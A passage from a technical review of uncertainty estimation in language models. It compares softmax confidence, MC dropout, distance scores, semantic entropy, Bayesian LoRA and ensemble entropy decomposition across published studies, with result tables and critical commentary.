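- Spectral normalisation divides the weight matrix of a layer in the classification head by its largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The aim is to keep distances between texts meaningful.
- An error penalty raises the loss when a wrong answer has more confidence than a right one.
- A clustering penalty pulls texts with the same label together and pushes the others apart.

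The table gives the area under ELECTRA's risk-coverage curve, where lower is better:

| Score | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | Names, per token | Names, per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 22.32 | 17.93 | 49.48 | 6.08 | 18.81 |
| Softmax confidence, error penalty | 14.62 | 14.56 | 56.97 | 6.84 | 21.31 |
| MC dropout, averaged maximum probability | 14.38 | 14.00 | 42.95 | 6.04 | 15.79 |
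| MC dropout, probability variance | 13.97 | 12.90 | 44.35 | 6.32 | 16.05 |
| Distance | 13.69 | 13.08 | 41.73 | 10.33 | 17.05 |
| Distance, spectral normalisation | 13.44 | 11.77 | 40.07 | 7.21 | 17.29 |
| Distance, spectral normalisation and clustering penalty | 12.04 | 12.05 | 39.37 | 6.90 | 17.02 |

These areas appear to be the sum of the risks at every coverage level. MRPC has about 400 test pairs, so an area of 22.32 corresponds to an average risk of about 5.5%, and 14.38 to about 3.5%.

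On all three classification tasks, distance with spectral normalisation matched or beat MC dropout with a fraction of the computation. The results for DeBERTa were similar, and the distance score was again best on CoLA. DeBERTa's areas with MC dropout and the averaged maximum probability were 15.06 on MRPC, 13.59 on SST-2 and 55.17 on CoLA.

When tagging names, the distance score did worse than softmax confidence on single tokens, while MC dropout did about as well as softmax confidence. MC dropout was better at identifying sentences with at least one wrong tag. Vazhentsev and colleagues concede that the theory behind spectral normalisation covers residual networks but not attention layers in general.

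On MRPC, training with the error penalty alone improved softmax confidence almost as much as MC dropout did. It cut the area from 22.32 to 14.62, still with one forward pass per text. But on CoLA and on names, the penalty made softmax confidence worse.

The study also plots the accuracy ELECTRA would reach if an annotator who never errs labelled the inputs it was least certain about. On MRPC, ELECTRA alone was right on 88.4% of pairs. Giving the annotator the 20% of pairs that MC dropout ranked as most uncertain raised accuracy to 96.0%. Choosing the 20% by normalised distance gave 95.2%, and choosing by softmax confidence gave 94.7%. Random selection would have given 90.7%, so softmax confidence achieved most of MC dropout's gain over random selection.

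MC dropout's 1.3-point advantage amounts to about five sentence pairs. Dropout may account for only part of this difference, because the plotted version of MC dropout was also trained with the error penalty, while the softmax baseline was not. At a 40% rejection rate, the distance score reached 98.5%, 1.7 points above softmax confidence.

### Two studies that favour softmax confidence

In *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) concluded that softmax confidence is often good enough. They trained convolutional networks on two kinds of word vector, GloVe and the output of BERT, and tested the networks on five datasets. For MC dropout, they used fifty passes at a dropout rate of 0.5.

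On newsgroup posts represented by BERT vectors, removing the 20% most uncertain posts raised the F1 score from 0.858 to 0.945 with softmax confidence, and from 0.859 to 0.923 with the averaged dropout probabilities. With an uncertainty score based on the class predicted in each of the fifty dropout passes, F1 reached 0.939. The expected calibration error (ECE) of softmax confidence and MC dropout differed by less than 0.01 on every dataset.

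However, Holm and colleagues applied dropout only in the final dropout layer, and mention that dropout throughout the network might do better. Their result therefore agrees with Shelmanov and colleagues' finding for the last layer, and does not contradict the gains that Vazhentsev and colleagues obtained by applying dropout in all layers.

The difference in computing time is also less clear than the reported figures suggest. Holm and colleagues describe softmax confidence as about ten times faster, and their table gives ratios from 12 on Amazon reviews to about 270 on SST-2. But the times behind these ratios evidently exclude BERT, which could not have processed some 4,000 newsgroup posts in the 0.013 seconds listed for softmax confidence. A deployed system has to run BERT once anyway, so repeating only the last layer adds little time, as it did for ELECTRA.

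MC dropout did have an advantage when Holm and colleagues added random noise to the BERT vectors of the test posts, because softmax confidence became far more overconfident than the dropout average. They therefore recommend softmax confidence mainly where the classifier is accurate and errors do little harm.

The broadest comparison is by Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on six datasets and tested it on 17, which included related data from other sources and adversarial sets written to mislead such models. The table gives the average risk over all coverage levels in percent, first for softmax confidence and then for MC dropout with thirty passes:

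| Training data | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (paraphrase) | 2.00 / 1.80 | 31.72 / 23.61 | 60.90 / 62.52 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 6.13 / 5.35 | 40.46 / 38.21 | 63.88 / 65.62 |
| SQuAD (questions) | 6.71 / 6.00 | 46.73 / 44.35 | 33.69 / 33.05 |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.78 / 2.47 | 23.34 / 23.81 | 32.40 / 32.47 |
| MNLI (inference) | 5.47 / 4.92 | 16.48 / 16.18 | 28.39 / 29.18 |
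| DNLI (inference) | 7.36 / 6.69 | 53.59 / 53.67 | 51.85 / 53.24 |

Varshney and colleagues conclude that no method "consistently and considerably" outperforms softmax confidence. Their in-domain results are more favourable to MC dropout than this suggests, since its risk was 9 to 13% lower than that of softmax confidence on all six datasets. They quote an average gain of only 0.28 points on the inference tasks, but that figure matches their version with ten passes, and the gain with thirty passes was 0.51 points.

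The conclusion holds better for the other two columns. Out of domain, MC dropout helped a lot on QQP but hardly at all on inference. On the adversarial sets, it was worse in five of the six rows. The adversarial paraphrase sets come from scrambling words, which gives pairs such as "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris". A model that judges paraphrases by their shared words will probably make the same mistake under nearly every dropout mask, so agreement between passes is not evidence that the answer is right.

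### Why the studies disagree

Both large comparisons include MRPC. When the areas are put on the same scale, softmax confidence did about equally well in both, with an average risk of about 5.5% for ELECTRA and 6.1% for BERT. MC dropout reduced this risk by 36% in Vazhentsev and colleagues' study and by 13% in Varshney and colleagues'.

An unstable baseline probably explains part of the gap. Over six seeds, the area for softmax confidence on MRPC had a standard deviation of 8.08, compared with 2.07 for MC dropout. The standard error of the softmax average is about 3.3, so the true improvement could be much smaller than 36%. The large spread also suggests that a few bad training runs raised the softmax average, and that dropout helped most in those runs.

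The amount of training data should matter too. With few labelled texts, many weight settings fit the data, which leaves more model uncertainty for dropout to detect. Vazhentsev and colleagues cut two of their four datasets to a tenth of their size, and MRPC has only 3,700 training pairs. However, in Varshney and colleagues' table, MC dropout reduced risk by 13% on MRPC and by 11% on the far larger SNLI, which gives this explanation little support.

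The choice of measure can make a modest benefit look large. The area under the risk-coverage curve depends heavily on the few most confident answers. In the ten-review example, the average risk is 0.15. Moving the wrong answer from fourth place to first would raise it to 0.34, worse than the 0.30 expected from a random order, but the risk when the model answers seven reviews would still be 14%. On MRPC, ELECTRA's area falls by 36%, while accuracy rises by barely more than a point when a person handles a fifth of the texts. When the number of texts people can check is known, it is better to compare the scores at the corresponding coverage.

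### Questions from unfamiliar sources

In practice, models receive a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, simulated this with a BERT model that answers a question by marking a span of words in a passage. They trained it on SQuAD and tested it on mixtures of half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of five other datasets. Its accuracy was 81% on SQuAD and between 18% and 48% on the other datasets, so refusing every unfamiliar question would discard many correct answers.

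Softmax confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to reflect the drop in accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. In a mixture of the two, both pass the same threshold despite this difference in accuracy. The problem largely disappeared when all the test questions came from one source.

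Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a random forest, to predict whether BERT's answer is right. Its inputs are the five highest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They call this model a calibrator. Its training data came from SQuAD alone, or half from SQuAD and half from a different question set that did not appear in the test. The table gives the share of questions each method could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right:

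| Method | Forward passes | Share answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across dropout passes | 30 | 24.5 |
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 48.2 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 1 | 53.7 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and a second source | 1 | 56.1 |
| Average over dropout passes | 30 | 57.5 |
| Calibrator with dropout scores, SQuAD and a second source | 30 | 60.0 |
| Perfect ranking | – | 74.9 |

A calibrator with one forward pass thus came close to the dropout average, which used thirty. Part of its success may come from recognising a question's source by its passage length, because it answered only 51.7% of questions without that feature. It helped least with HotpotQA, the only dataset whose questions require combining several facts. When labelled questions from the new source were available, adding them to BERT's training data worked better than using them to train a calibrator.

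The variance failed badly, perhaps because there are so many possible answers. A long passage contains thousands of spans, so the best one may have a probability of 0.05 in every pass. Its variance is then close to zero, and the answer is scored as certain. The average probability across passes stays low, which correctly indicates that the answer is uncertain.

### Learning which features go with errors

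A more recent method also learns from the classifier's mistakes, but looks inside the network for its evidence. Ficsor and Berend (2025), in *SUE*, write the summary vector of each text as a sparse combination of learned patterns, called atoms, so that only a few of several hundred atoms have a nonzero coefficient. On labelled held-out texts, they measure how strongly each atom k goes with right answers:

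Φ_k = ln [P(k, right) / (P(k) P(right))]

The uncertainty of a new text is −Σ_k α_k Φ_k, where α_k is the coefficient of atom k. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of held-out texts, on 95% of those with atom 1 and on 50% of those with atom 2. Then Φ_1 is 0.17 and Φ_2 is −0.47. A text with coefficients of 0.6 for atom 1 and 0.2 for atom 2 has an uncertainty of about −0.01, and swapping the coefficients raises it to 0.25.

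The table shows results for BERT-base on two sets of social-media and forum comments (Twitter and Jigsaw), on ParaDetox, a set of toxic and neutral sentences, and on the first round of ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference test. The measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve in excess of a perfect ranking, times 100:

| Score | ParaDetox | Twitter | Jigsaw | ANLI, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
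| Softmax confidence | 0.37 | 1.85 | 0.65 | 37.00 |
| MC dropout, averaged maximum probability | 0.30 | 1.73 | 0.55 | 36.70 |
| MC dropout, probability variance | 0.27 | 1.88 | 0.58 | 38.52 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.52 | 4.00 | 5.91 | 46.62 |
| SUE | 0.46 | 1.95 | 0.40 | 29.55 |

BERT-base was right on only 39% of the ANLI items, and at that accuracy a random ranking would give an excess of about 37. Softmax confidence and MC dropout were therefore no better than chance at finding errors, and SUE was somewhat better. Ficsor and Berend take this as evidence that their method, SUE, is strongest where the classifier is weak. But SUE also learned from answers labelled right or wrong, which the other scores did not use, so a calibrator like that of Kamath and colleagues would have been a fairer comparison.

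On MRPC with BERT-large, the excess was 11.64 for SUE, 17.04 for softmax confidence and between 29.59 and 31.01 for MC dropout. The MC dropout figures are strangely high. A random ranking gives an excess of 29.6 only if about 38% of answers are wrong, whereas ELECTRA got 11.6% wrong on this task. Either this BERT-large model was unusually poor, or many of its errors were among the answers that MC dropout rated least uncertain. Both explanations would point to a fault in one trained model more than to a weakness of MC dropout on MRPC, where two other studies found that it helped.

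### Other languages and smaller training sets

Most of this evidence concerns English. Ulmer and colleagues compared eight models on recognising the purpose of a voice command in English, marking names in Danish, and tagging parts of speech in Finnish. They trained each model on datasets of three sizes, from 10,000 to 15,000 texts in English and from 1,000 to 4,000 in Danish. They also tested the models on unfamiliar material such as tweets, hospital records and poetry. The models included an LSTM and a transformer with MC dropout, but none used SGLD, which the other selective-prediction studies also left out.

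Pre-trained BERT models and ensembles of LSTMs gave the best results overall. Uncertainty scores from single LSTMs separated familiar from unfamiliar text poorly, and in Danish only the BERT models did visibly better than chance. The Danish result is based on just 109 unfamiliar texts.

More training data sometimes made the uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar text worse, which surprised the researchers. This is possibly because more examples from one source make a network more confident in general, even on text unlike those examples. The threshold therefore still needs to be tested on new material, even after more labelled data has been collected from the usual source.

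Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, trained a multilingual BERT to tell complex sentences from simple ones in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian, and used it to test nine uncertainty scores. Softmax confidence was among the best scores on this dataset, and abstaining on the least confident 10% of sentences raised the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.85. Softmax confidence took 1.6 seconds per test fold, compared with 5.8 for Mahalanobis distance and 21.1 for MC dropout with twenty passes.

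They then applied the classifier to encyclopedia articles and news, partly in languages absent from its training data, such as Catalan and Spanish. Its average F1 score fell from 0.83 to below 0.70, and abstaining helped less. The distance-based scores became erratic and sometimes lowered the F1 score, although Mahalanobis distance had been the most consistent score on the original data. When nearly every text is far from the training set, distance may be a poor indicator of which answers are wrong.

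MC dropout held up better, but only when the scores were computed from the average of the dropout passes. Khallaf and Sharoff found BALD and the probability variance too unstable to trust. In the question-answering results, too, the average over dropout passes beat softmax confidence, and the variance did much worse.

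## Uncertainty for generated text

A classifier picks from a short list of labels, but a translation system or chatbot writes whole sentences and can word a correct answer in many ways. Anyone estimating its uncertainty therefore has to decide whether to measure confidence in the exact words or in their meaning.

### The probability of a sentence

A text generator works like a softmax classifier that runs once per token, with its whole vocabulary as the labels. At step t it computes a probability for the next token y_t from the input x and the tokens written so far, y_<t. The probability of the output is the product over all steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

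ln p(y | x) = Σ_t ln p(y_t | y_<t, x)

This sequence log-probability falls as the output gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.60 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.006. The length-normalised form divides the sum by the number of tokens T:

(1/T) Σ_t ln p(y_t | y_<t, x)

Perplexity is the exponential of minus this number, so the two always rank outputs in the same order.

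Neither form recognises paraphrases. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, give the example of a question about the capital of Scotland. Suppose a model has three possible answers, with one token per word:

| Answer | Probability | Log-probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh | 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.13 |
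| It is Edinburgh | 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.27 |
| It is Glasgow | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.77 |

The model gives Edinburgh a probability of 0.90, but this is split equally between two correct sentences, so each has a probability of only 0.45 and looks uncertain. Length normalisation doesn't solve this, and it also scores the longer sentence as more certain, although both have the same probability and meaning.

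An average over tokens can also hide a few wrong words. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) shows two translations from Estonian that people rated 62 and 1 out of 100, although their length-normalised log-probabilities were almost equal, at −0.50 and −0.48. In the bad translation, very high probabilities for common function words offset low ones for the words that carried the meaning.

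### Token calibration in translation models

Researchers studied these problems in translation before chatbots became common. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, tested six published models, five built from LSTMs and one transformer. They gave each model the beginning of a human translation and compared its next-token probabilities with the token that followed. Their version of expected calibration error (ECE) covers the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability.

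The ECE ranged from 0.029 for the transformer to 0.098 for an English–Vietnamese LSTM. In that LSTM's most confident bin, average confidence was 0.98 and accuracy was 0.82. The LSTMs were overconfident, while the transformer, which was trained with label smoothing, was slightly underconfident. A good synonym counts as an error in these figures if the human translator chose another word.

The end-of-sentence token had the worst calibration. When one English–German LSTM predicted this token with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was right only 60% of the time.

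Miscalibrated token probabilities can lead to the wrong sentence, because translation systems usually search for the most probable sequence. Beam search keeps several partial translations and extends the most probable ones. In Kumar and Sarawagi's example, the correct output is "That's awesome", and a model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4. If "awesome" then has a probability of 0.6 after "That's" and "ok" has 0.91 after "It's", the system chooses "It's ok", which has a probability of 0.364, over the correct sentence, which has 0.360. With better first probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the correct sentence would have a probability of 0.42 and "It's ok" 0.27.

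Temperature scaling can therefore change a translation, although it can't change a classifier's label. Kumar and Sarawagi replaced the single temperature with one that varies by token, depending on the token's probability, how widely the model spreads its attention, and how much of the source sentence it has covered. They also added a separate correction for the end token. These changes lowered the transformer's ECE from 0.029 to 0.017, whereas a single temperature raised it to 0.054. For the LSTMs, a single temperature did almost as well as the varying one.

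Using a single temperature also lowered BLEU by 0.1 or 0.2 points in five of the six models. BLEU measures translation quality from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

### Predicting how good a translation is

Fomicheva and colleagues compared uncertainty scores with human judgement. They trained transformers for six language pairs, used them to translate Wikipedia sentences, and had professional translators rate the translations from 0 to 100. They ran MC dropout with 30 forward passes at the training dropout rate of 0.3.

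They computed the length-normalised log-probability of the finished translation in each pass and took the average and the variance. For another score, they generated new translations under different masks and measured how similar the wordings were. The table gives the correlation with the human ratings on 1,000 test sentences per language pair, with the sign of the variance reversed. The last row shows the result for a system trained on 7,000 rated translations.

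| Score | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Dropout average | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Dropout variance | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Similarity of dropout translations | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
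| Trained on ratings | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The dropout average beat the single pass on every language pair, and the variance always came last. As with question answering, a poor output can have a low probability in every pass and hence a low variance. All scores did badly on English–German, where most translations were good and so differed little in quality.

Fomicheva and colleagues take the gain from averaging as evidence that ordinary translation probabilities are poorly calibrated. The correlation can't establish that, because adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves it unchanged.

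Their test on unfamiliar text is more informative about model uncertainty. They compared Estonian sentences similar to the training data with the 500 Wikipedia sentences furthest from it. With one ordinary pass, the average log-probability per token was nearly the same for both groups (−0.440 and −0.445), but with dropout it was lower for the unfamiliar sentences (−0.685, compared with −0.592). The difference in averages was statistically significant, but it doesn't measure how reliably the score would identify a single unfamiliar sentence.

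### Dutch sentences in a German translator

Xiao, Gomez and Gal (*Wat zei je?*, 2020) used disagreement between dropout translations to detect input in the wrong language. They trained a transformer on 4.6 million German–English sentence pairs and tested it on 3,000 German and 3,000 Dutch sentences. Dutch shares much of its vocabulary with German, but the model translated most of the Dutch into nonsense.

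Their score, BLEUVar, compares the translations y_i made under different dropout masks. Up to a constant factor, it is

BLEUVar = Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (100 − BLEU(y_i, y_j))²

Averaged over pairs, it is 0 if all translations are identical and 10,000 if no two overlap. These were the average values by length of the output in words:

| Source | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
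| German | 2,580 | 1,867 | 1,614 | 1,508 | 1,503 | 2,794 |
| Dutch | 4,772 | 5,388 | 5,580 | 6,039 | 6,706 | 7,043 |

Even the lowest Dutch average is far above the highest German one, so sentence length does not explain the difference. With ten dropout translations per sentence, BLEUVar separated the two languages clearly, but the probability-based scores did not. BLEUVar also ranked translations of German input well. The 20% with the lowest BLEUVar had a BLEU of 42.9, compared with 32.1 for a random 20%.

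The advantage depended on how unfamiliar the input was. When Xiao and colleagues trained on all 4.6 million pairs and translated ordinary English news into German, a length-adjusted log-probability from one pass did slightly better than the dropout scores. With only 50,000 training pairs, BLEUVar did better.

The paper's definition of BLEUVar differs from the calculation in its experiment. The definition compares two translations produced with the same weights, which by the law of total variance would measure data uncertainty. The experiment ran beam search once under each dropout mask. Beam search is deterministic, so all the disagreement between translations came from the masks. Xiao and colleagues did not compare BLEUVar with the disagreement between translations sampled from fixed weights, which might also have detected the Dutch sentences.

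### Forcing dropout on in a large language model

Many current large language models are trained without dropout, and Gal and Ghahramani's argument for Monte Carlo dropout does not cover dropout added only at inference. In that case, the variation between forward passes measures how sensitive the network is to randomly dropped units, and only testing can show whether this sensitivity correlates with errors.

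*Distilling What Matters*, a paper from September 2026, used forced dropout while training small "student" models to imitate larger "teachers". It aimed to skip batches on which the teacher is unreliable. The program computes a BALD score at each token from the next-token distributions of several dropout passes, usually three, and averages the scores over the text. It skips a batch if the teacher's score is high compared with its earlier scores and the student's score is not.

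To check the signal, the researchers ran two teachers on 500 texts with three passes each:

| Teacher | Mean BALD | Range | Mean change in top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.049 | 0.013–0.107 | 0.074 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.152 | 0.057–0.239 | 0.079 |

BALD was above zero for every text, which shows only that the dropout masks changed the output, as random masks almost always do. The paper presents this result as proof of a genuine signal.

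The researchers also tested whether high BALD is associated with factual errors, using a third teacher, OpenLLaMA-7B. Another language model graded the teacher's answers for factual accuracy from 0 to 100. The average grade was 25.2 for batches the BALD rule would skip and 28.6 for the rest (p = 0.06), and a further test gave p = 0.26. The researchers therefore don't claim that the rule selects factual errors.

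When the five students trained with the paper's own loss, skipping batches raised each one's average overlap with reference answers by 0.5 to 2.9 points. With the standard distillation loss, it made all five worse, some slightly and others clearly. The gains may therefore depend on how skipping interacts with the loss, so they are weak evidence that BALD found the teacher's mistakes. Running three passes increased training time by 42% for instruction following and 170% for code.

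Token-level BALD also counts disagreement about wording. One pass might give "The" a probability of 0.9 and "It" 0.1 as the first word of the answer about Scotland, and another pass might reverse the two. BALD at that token is then 0.37, even if both passes go on to name Edinburgh.

### Why semantic entropy is not MC dropout

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and others proposed in 2023, deals directly with paraphrases. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a common version:

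1. Sample k answers to the same question at a temperature above zero.
2. Use a model trained on inference between sentences to check each pair of answers. Two answers go into the same cluster if each one implies the other.
3. Let p(C) be the share of answers in cluster C, and compute H = −Σ_C p(C) ln p(C).

Suppose ten samples contain "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" five times, "It is Edinburgh" four times and "It is Glasgow" once. The entropy over exact wordings is 0.94, while the entropy over the two meanings, which have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.33. If the sentence probabilities are available, one can add them up for each meaning instead of counting answers. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, does this for open models.

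Semantic entropy and BLEUVar both compare several outputs for the same input. BLEUVar's outputs vary because MC dropout changes the weights between passes, whereas semantic entropy keeps the weights fixed at θ̂ and samples different tokens from p(y | x, θ̂). More samples give a better estimate of that distribution but add no information about what other plausible weights would predict. With a single weight setting, the model-uncertainty term is zero in the Bayesian split of total entropy into data and model uncertainty.

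If one training run produces a model that gives the answer Edinburgh a probability of 0.99, and another produces a model that gives Glasgow 0.99, semantic entropy is about 0.06 in each model because nearly all its samples agree. Averaging the two models' predictions raises the entropy to 0.69, almost all of it from the disagreement between the models. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* notes that semantic entropy is zero when a model is consistently wrong, and suggests that a low token probability might still reveal the error.

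Semantic entropy can detect missing knowledge if a model that hasn't learned a fact spreads its probability over several guesses. But it is also high for prompts such as "Name a Scottish city", which have many right answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that resample the output from those that resample the weights. It adds that the weights of large language models are too numerous, and often too inaccessible, for the usual approximations to the posterior.

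### A posterior over a small adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights that need a posterior. During fine-tuning, it freezes a layer's original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they contain only 65,536 weights. A Bayesian version puts a posterior on some or all of the weights in A and B and leaves W fixed.

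The methods differ in how they approximate this posterior:

- Laplace-LoRA fine-tunes the adapter as usual and then fits a Gaussian around the result.
- BLoB, according to *BaRA* (2026), learns the means and covariances together in a single fine-tuning run.
- *BaLoRA* (2026) treats only A as random, with more uncertainty for larger weights.
- *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) learns a distribution over which of the adapter's rank components are active. The paper reports better results than with random dropout of the same components.

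BaLoRA's average output equals the output of an ordinary LoRA pass, so a user can merge the adapter into W and predict without extra computation. The merged network gives only that average, however, so anyone who wants to use the spread as an uncertainty score must still compute it.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that their version adds about 420,000 parameters and takes 1.2 times the computing resources of ordinary LoRA to train. On models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, it reduced ECE by 84% in the best case. Corrections that need little computation can also achieve large reductions. In Sahin and colleagues' experiment with adapters on Qwen3-4B, temperature scaling more than halved the ECE.

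A posterior over the adapter also represents uncertainty only about what fine-tuning could have changed. If the original model has learned that Glasgow is the capital of Scotland, and the fine-tuning texts concern contract law, adapters drawn from the posterior may all leave that error in place, so their agreement would not be evidence that the answer is right.

### Token probabilities or repeated sampling?

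*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. When models answered without writing out their reasoning, Deg and EigV, two scores that measure how similar sampled answers are to one another, had the best overall rank. Plain sequence probability, which needs only one answer, came next.

The overall rank combines seven measures, and the separate results are less favourable to sampling. These are some of the figures for Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

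| Score | ROC AUC | Area under risk-coverage curve | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.676 | 0.775 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.702 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.744 | 0.66 |
| Deg | 0.699 | 0.731 | 0.50 |

Perplexity ranked right and wrong answers better than either sampling-based score, using only a single generation. Deg and sequence probability did better on ECE, but this is weak evidence of their usefulness here, because the model evidently got at most about a quarter of the questions right, which favours scores that tend to be low. Sequence probability is automatically low because it multiplies probabilities over tokens. Perplexity did worse on the mathematics questions, where its ROC AUC for the same model was 0.39, compared with 0.46 for semantic entropy and Deg. Both values are worse than chance, but the model solved only a few per cent of the problems,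 so these estimates are rough.

Grouping by meaning provides some of its benefit even without repeated sampling. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tokens with similar meanings within one generation. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the score for detecting wrong answers from 0.770 with plain probability to 0.827 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.891 to 0.902 on TriviaQA.

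Sampling can be used even when a provider returns text without token probabilities. *VLM-UQBench* computes nine scores developed for language models, but for Google's Gemini models it could use only the four that compare sampled answers.

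## Why these estimates are hard to apply to ensembles

Two separately trained networks can give opposite labels to a review in an unfamiliar dialect, each with near certainty, and the problem shows only when their predictions are compared, as in a deep ensemble. MC dropout, SGLD and softmax confidence each describe a single network. Applying them to every member of an ensemble and pooling the results takes a lot of computation, and the pooled numbers are easy to misread.

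### The cost of combining methods

An ensemble of five models, each using 20 dropout passes, needs 100 forward passes per text. With five copies of ELECTRA, classifying the SST-2 development set would take almost five and a half minutes, compared with about 3 seconds for one ordinary run of a single copy.

Most of those passes do little for the averaged prediction. Suppose that the probability of "positive" for some text varies between members with variance b, and between the passes of one member with variance w. With K members and M passes each, the average of all the passes has the variance

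b/K + w/(KM)

If b is 0.04 and w is 0.02, five members with 20 passes each give a standard error of 0.091, and five members with four passes each give 0.095. Running all 100 passes on one member gives a standard error of 0.20, because extra dropout masks do not average out the variation between training runs.

SGLD adds its noise during training, so someone with five fine-tuned classifiers would have to train all five again to use it. For Monte Carlo dropout, they could just switch on the dropout layers. If each SGLD run saves 19 networks, as in Gan and colleagues' sentence classification experiments, five runs produce 95 networks. At ELECTRA's size, these would fill about 42 gigabytes, and every new text would need 95 forward passes.

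Dropout and SGLD also require control of the network. A company that uses a hosted language model receives text, and sometimes token probabilities, but it can't switch dropout on or save weights. If its ensemble combines models from several providers, it can only compare their outputs.

### Splitting the entropy three ways

An ensemble with dropout has two kinds of disagreement, between the passes of one member and between the members themselves. Let p_km be the class probabilities from pass m of member k, p̄_k the average over that member's passes, and p̄ the average over everything. With H for entropy, define:

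Data uncertainty: D = (1/KM) Σ_k Σ_m H(p_km)

Disagreement within members: W = (1/K) Σ_k H(p̄_k) − D

Disagreement between members: B = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ_k H(p̄_k)

Adding the three lines gives D + W + B = H(p̄), the total entropy. W is the average of the members' own BALD scores. Neither W nor B can be negative, because the entropy of an average is never below the average of the entropies.

Take two members with two passes each. The table shows the probability of "positive" for three reviews:

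| | Review A | Review B | Review C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes of member 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Passes of member 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Total entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Data uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Disagreement within members | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Disagreement between members | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

All three reviews have the same total entropy, and the averaged prediction has the same confidence, 0.5, on each. A BALD score computed over all four passes separates review A from the other two but gives reviews B and C the same value, 0.49. Yet one member with dropout would have been enough to flag review B, whereas on review C each member alone looks certain even with dropout. Someone deciding whether a second training run is worthwhile needs to know the between-member term B separately from the within-member term W.

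For SGLD, where saved networks replace dropout passes, B can also be used to check the sampler. If every chain covered the whole posterior, their average predictions would be nearly the same and B would be close to zero. A large B means that the chains have explored different regions, so no single chain represents the posterior.

A few passes are not enough to separate W from B cleanly. Suppose a network outputs 0.95 or 0.05 on review B with equal probability, depending on the random mask. A member's average over 20 passes then has a standard deviation of 0.10, so even five identical copies of one network would show a B of about 0.02 by chance.

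### Why averaging lowers confidence

Let ŷ be the label that the ensemble chooses. Each member's probability for ŷ is at most that member's largest probability, so

p̄(ŷ) = (1/K) Σ_k p_k(ŷ) ≤ (1/K) Σ_k max_y p_k(y)

On every text, then, the ensemble is at most as confident as its members are on average, and it is less confident if its members prefer different labels. If each member is calibrated, meaning that its average confidence equals its accuracy, the ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed the members' average accuracy. If the ensemble is also more accurate than its members, which is the usual reason for building one, it must be underconfident.

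Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove the same result from the other direction by showing that if the members and the ensemble are all calibrated on average, the ensemble is no more accurate than its average member.

Averaging the confidences of an ensemble's members gives too low a value when they reach the same label from independent evidence. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and two classifiers judge them from independent evidence, one from the text and the other from the customer's order history. Each is right 80% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.8. When both choose "positive", the average is 0.8. But each classifier supplies odds of 4 to 1, and Bayes' rule multiplies them to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

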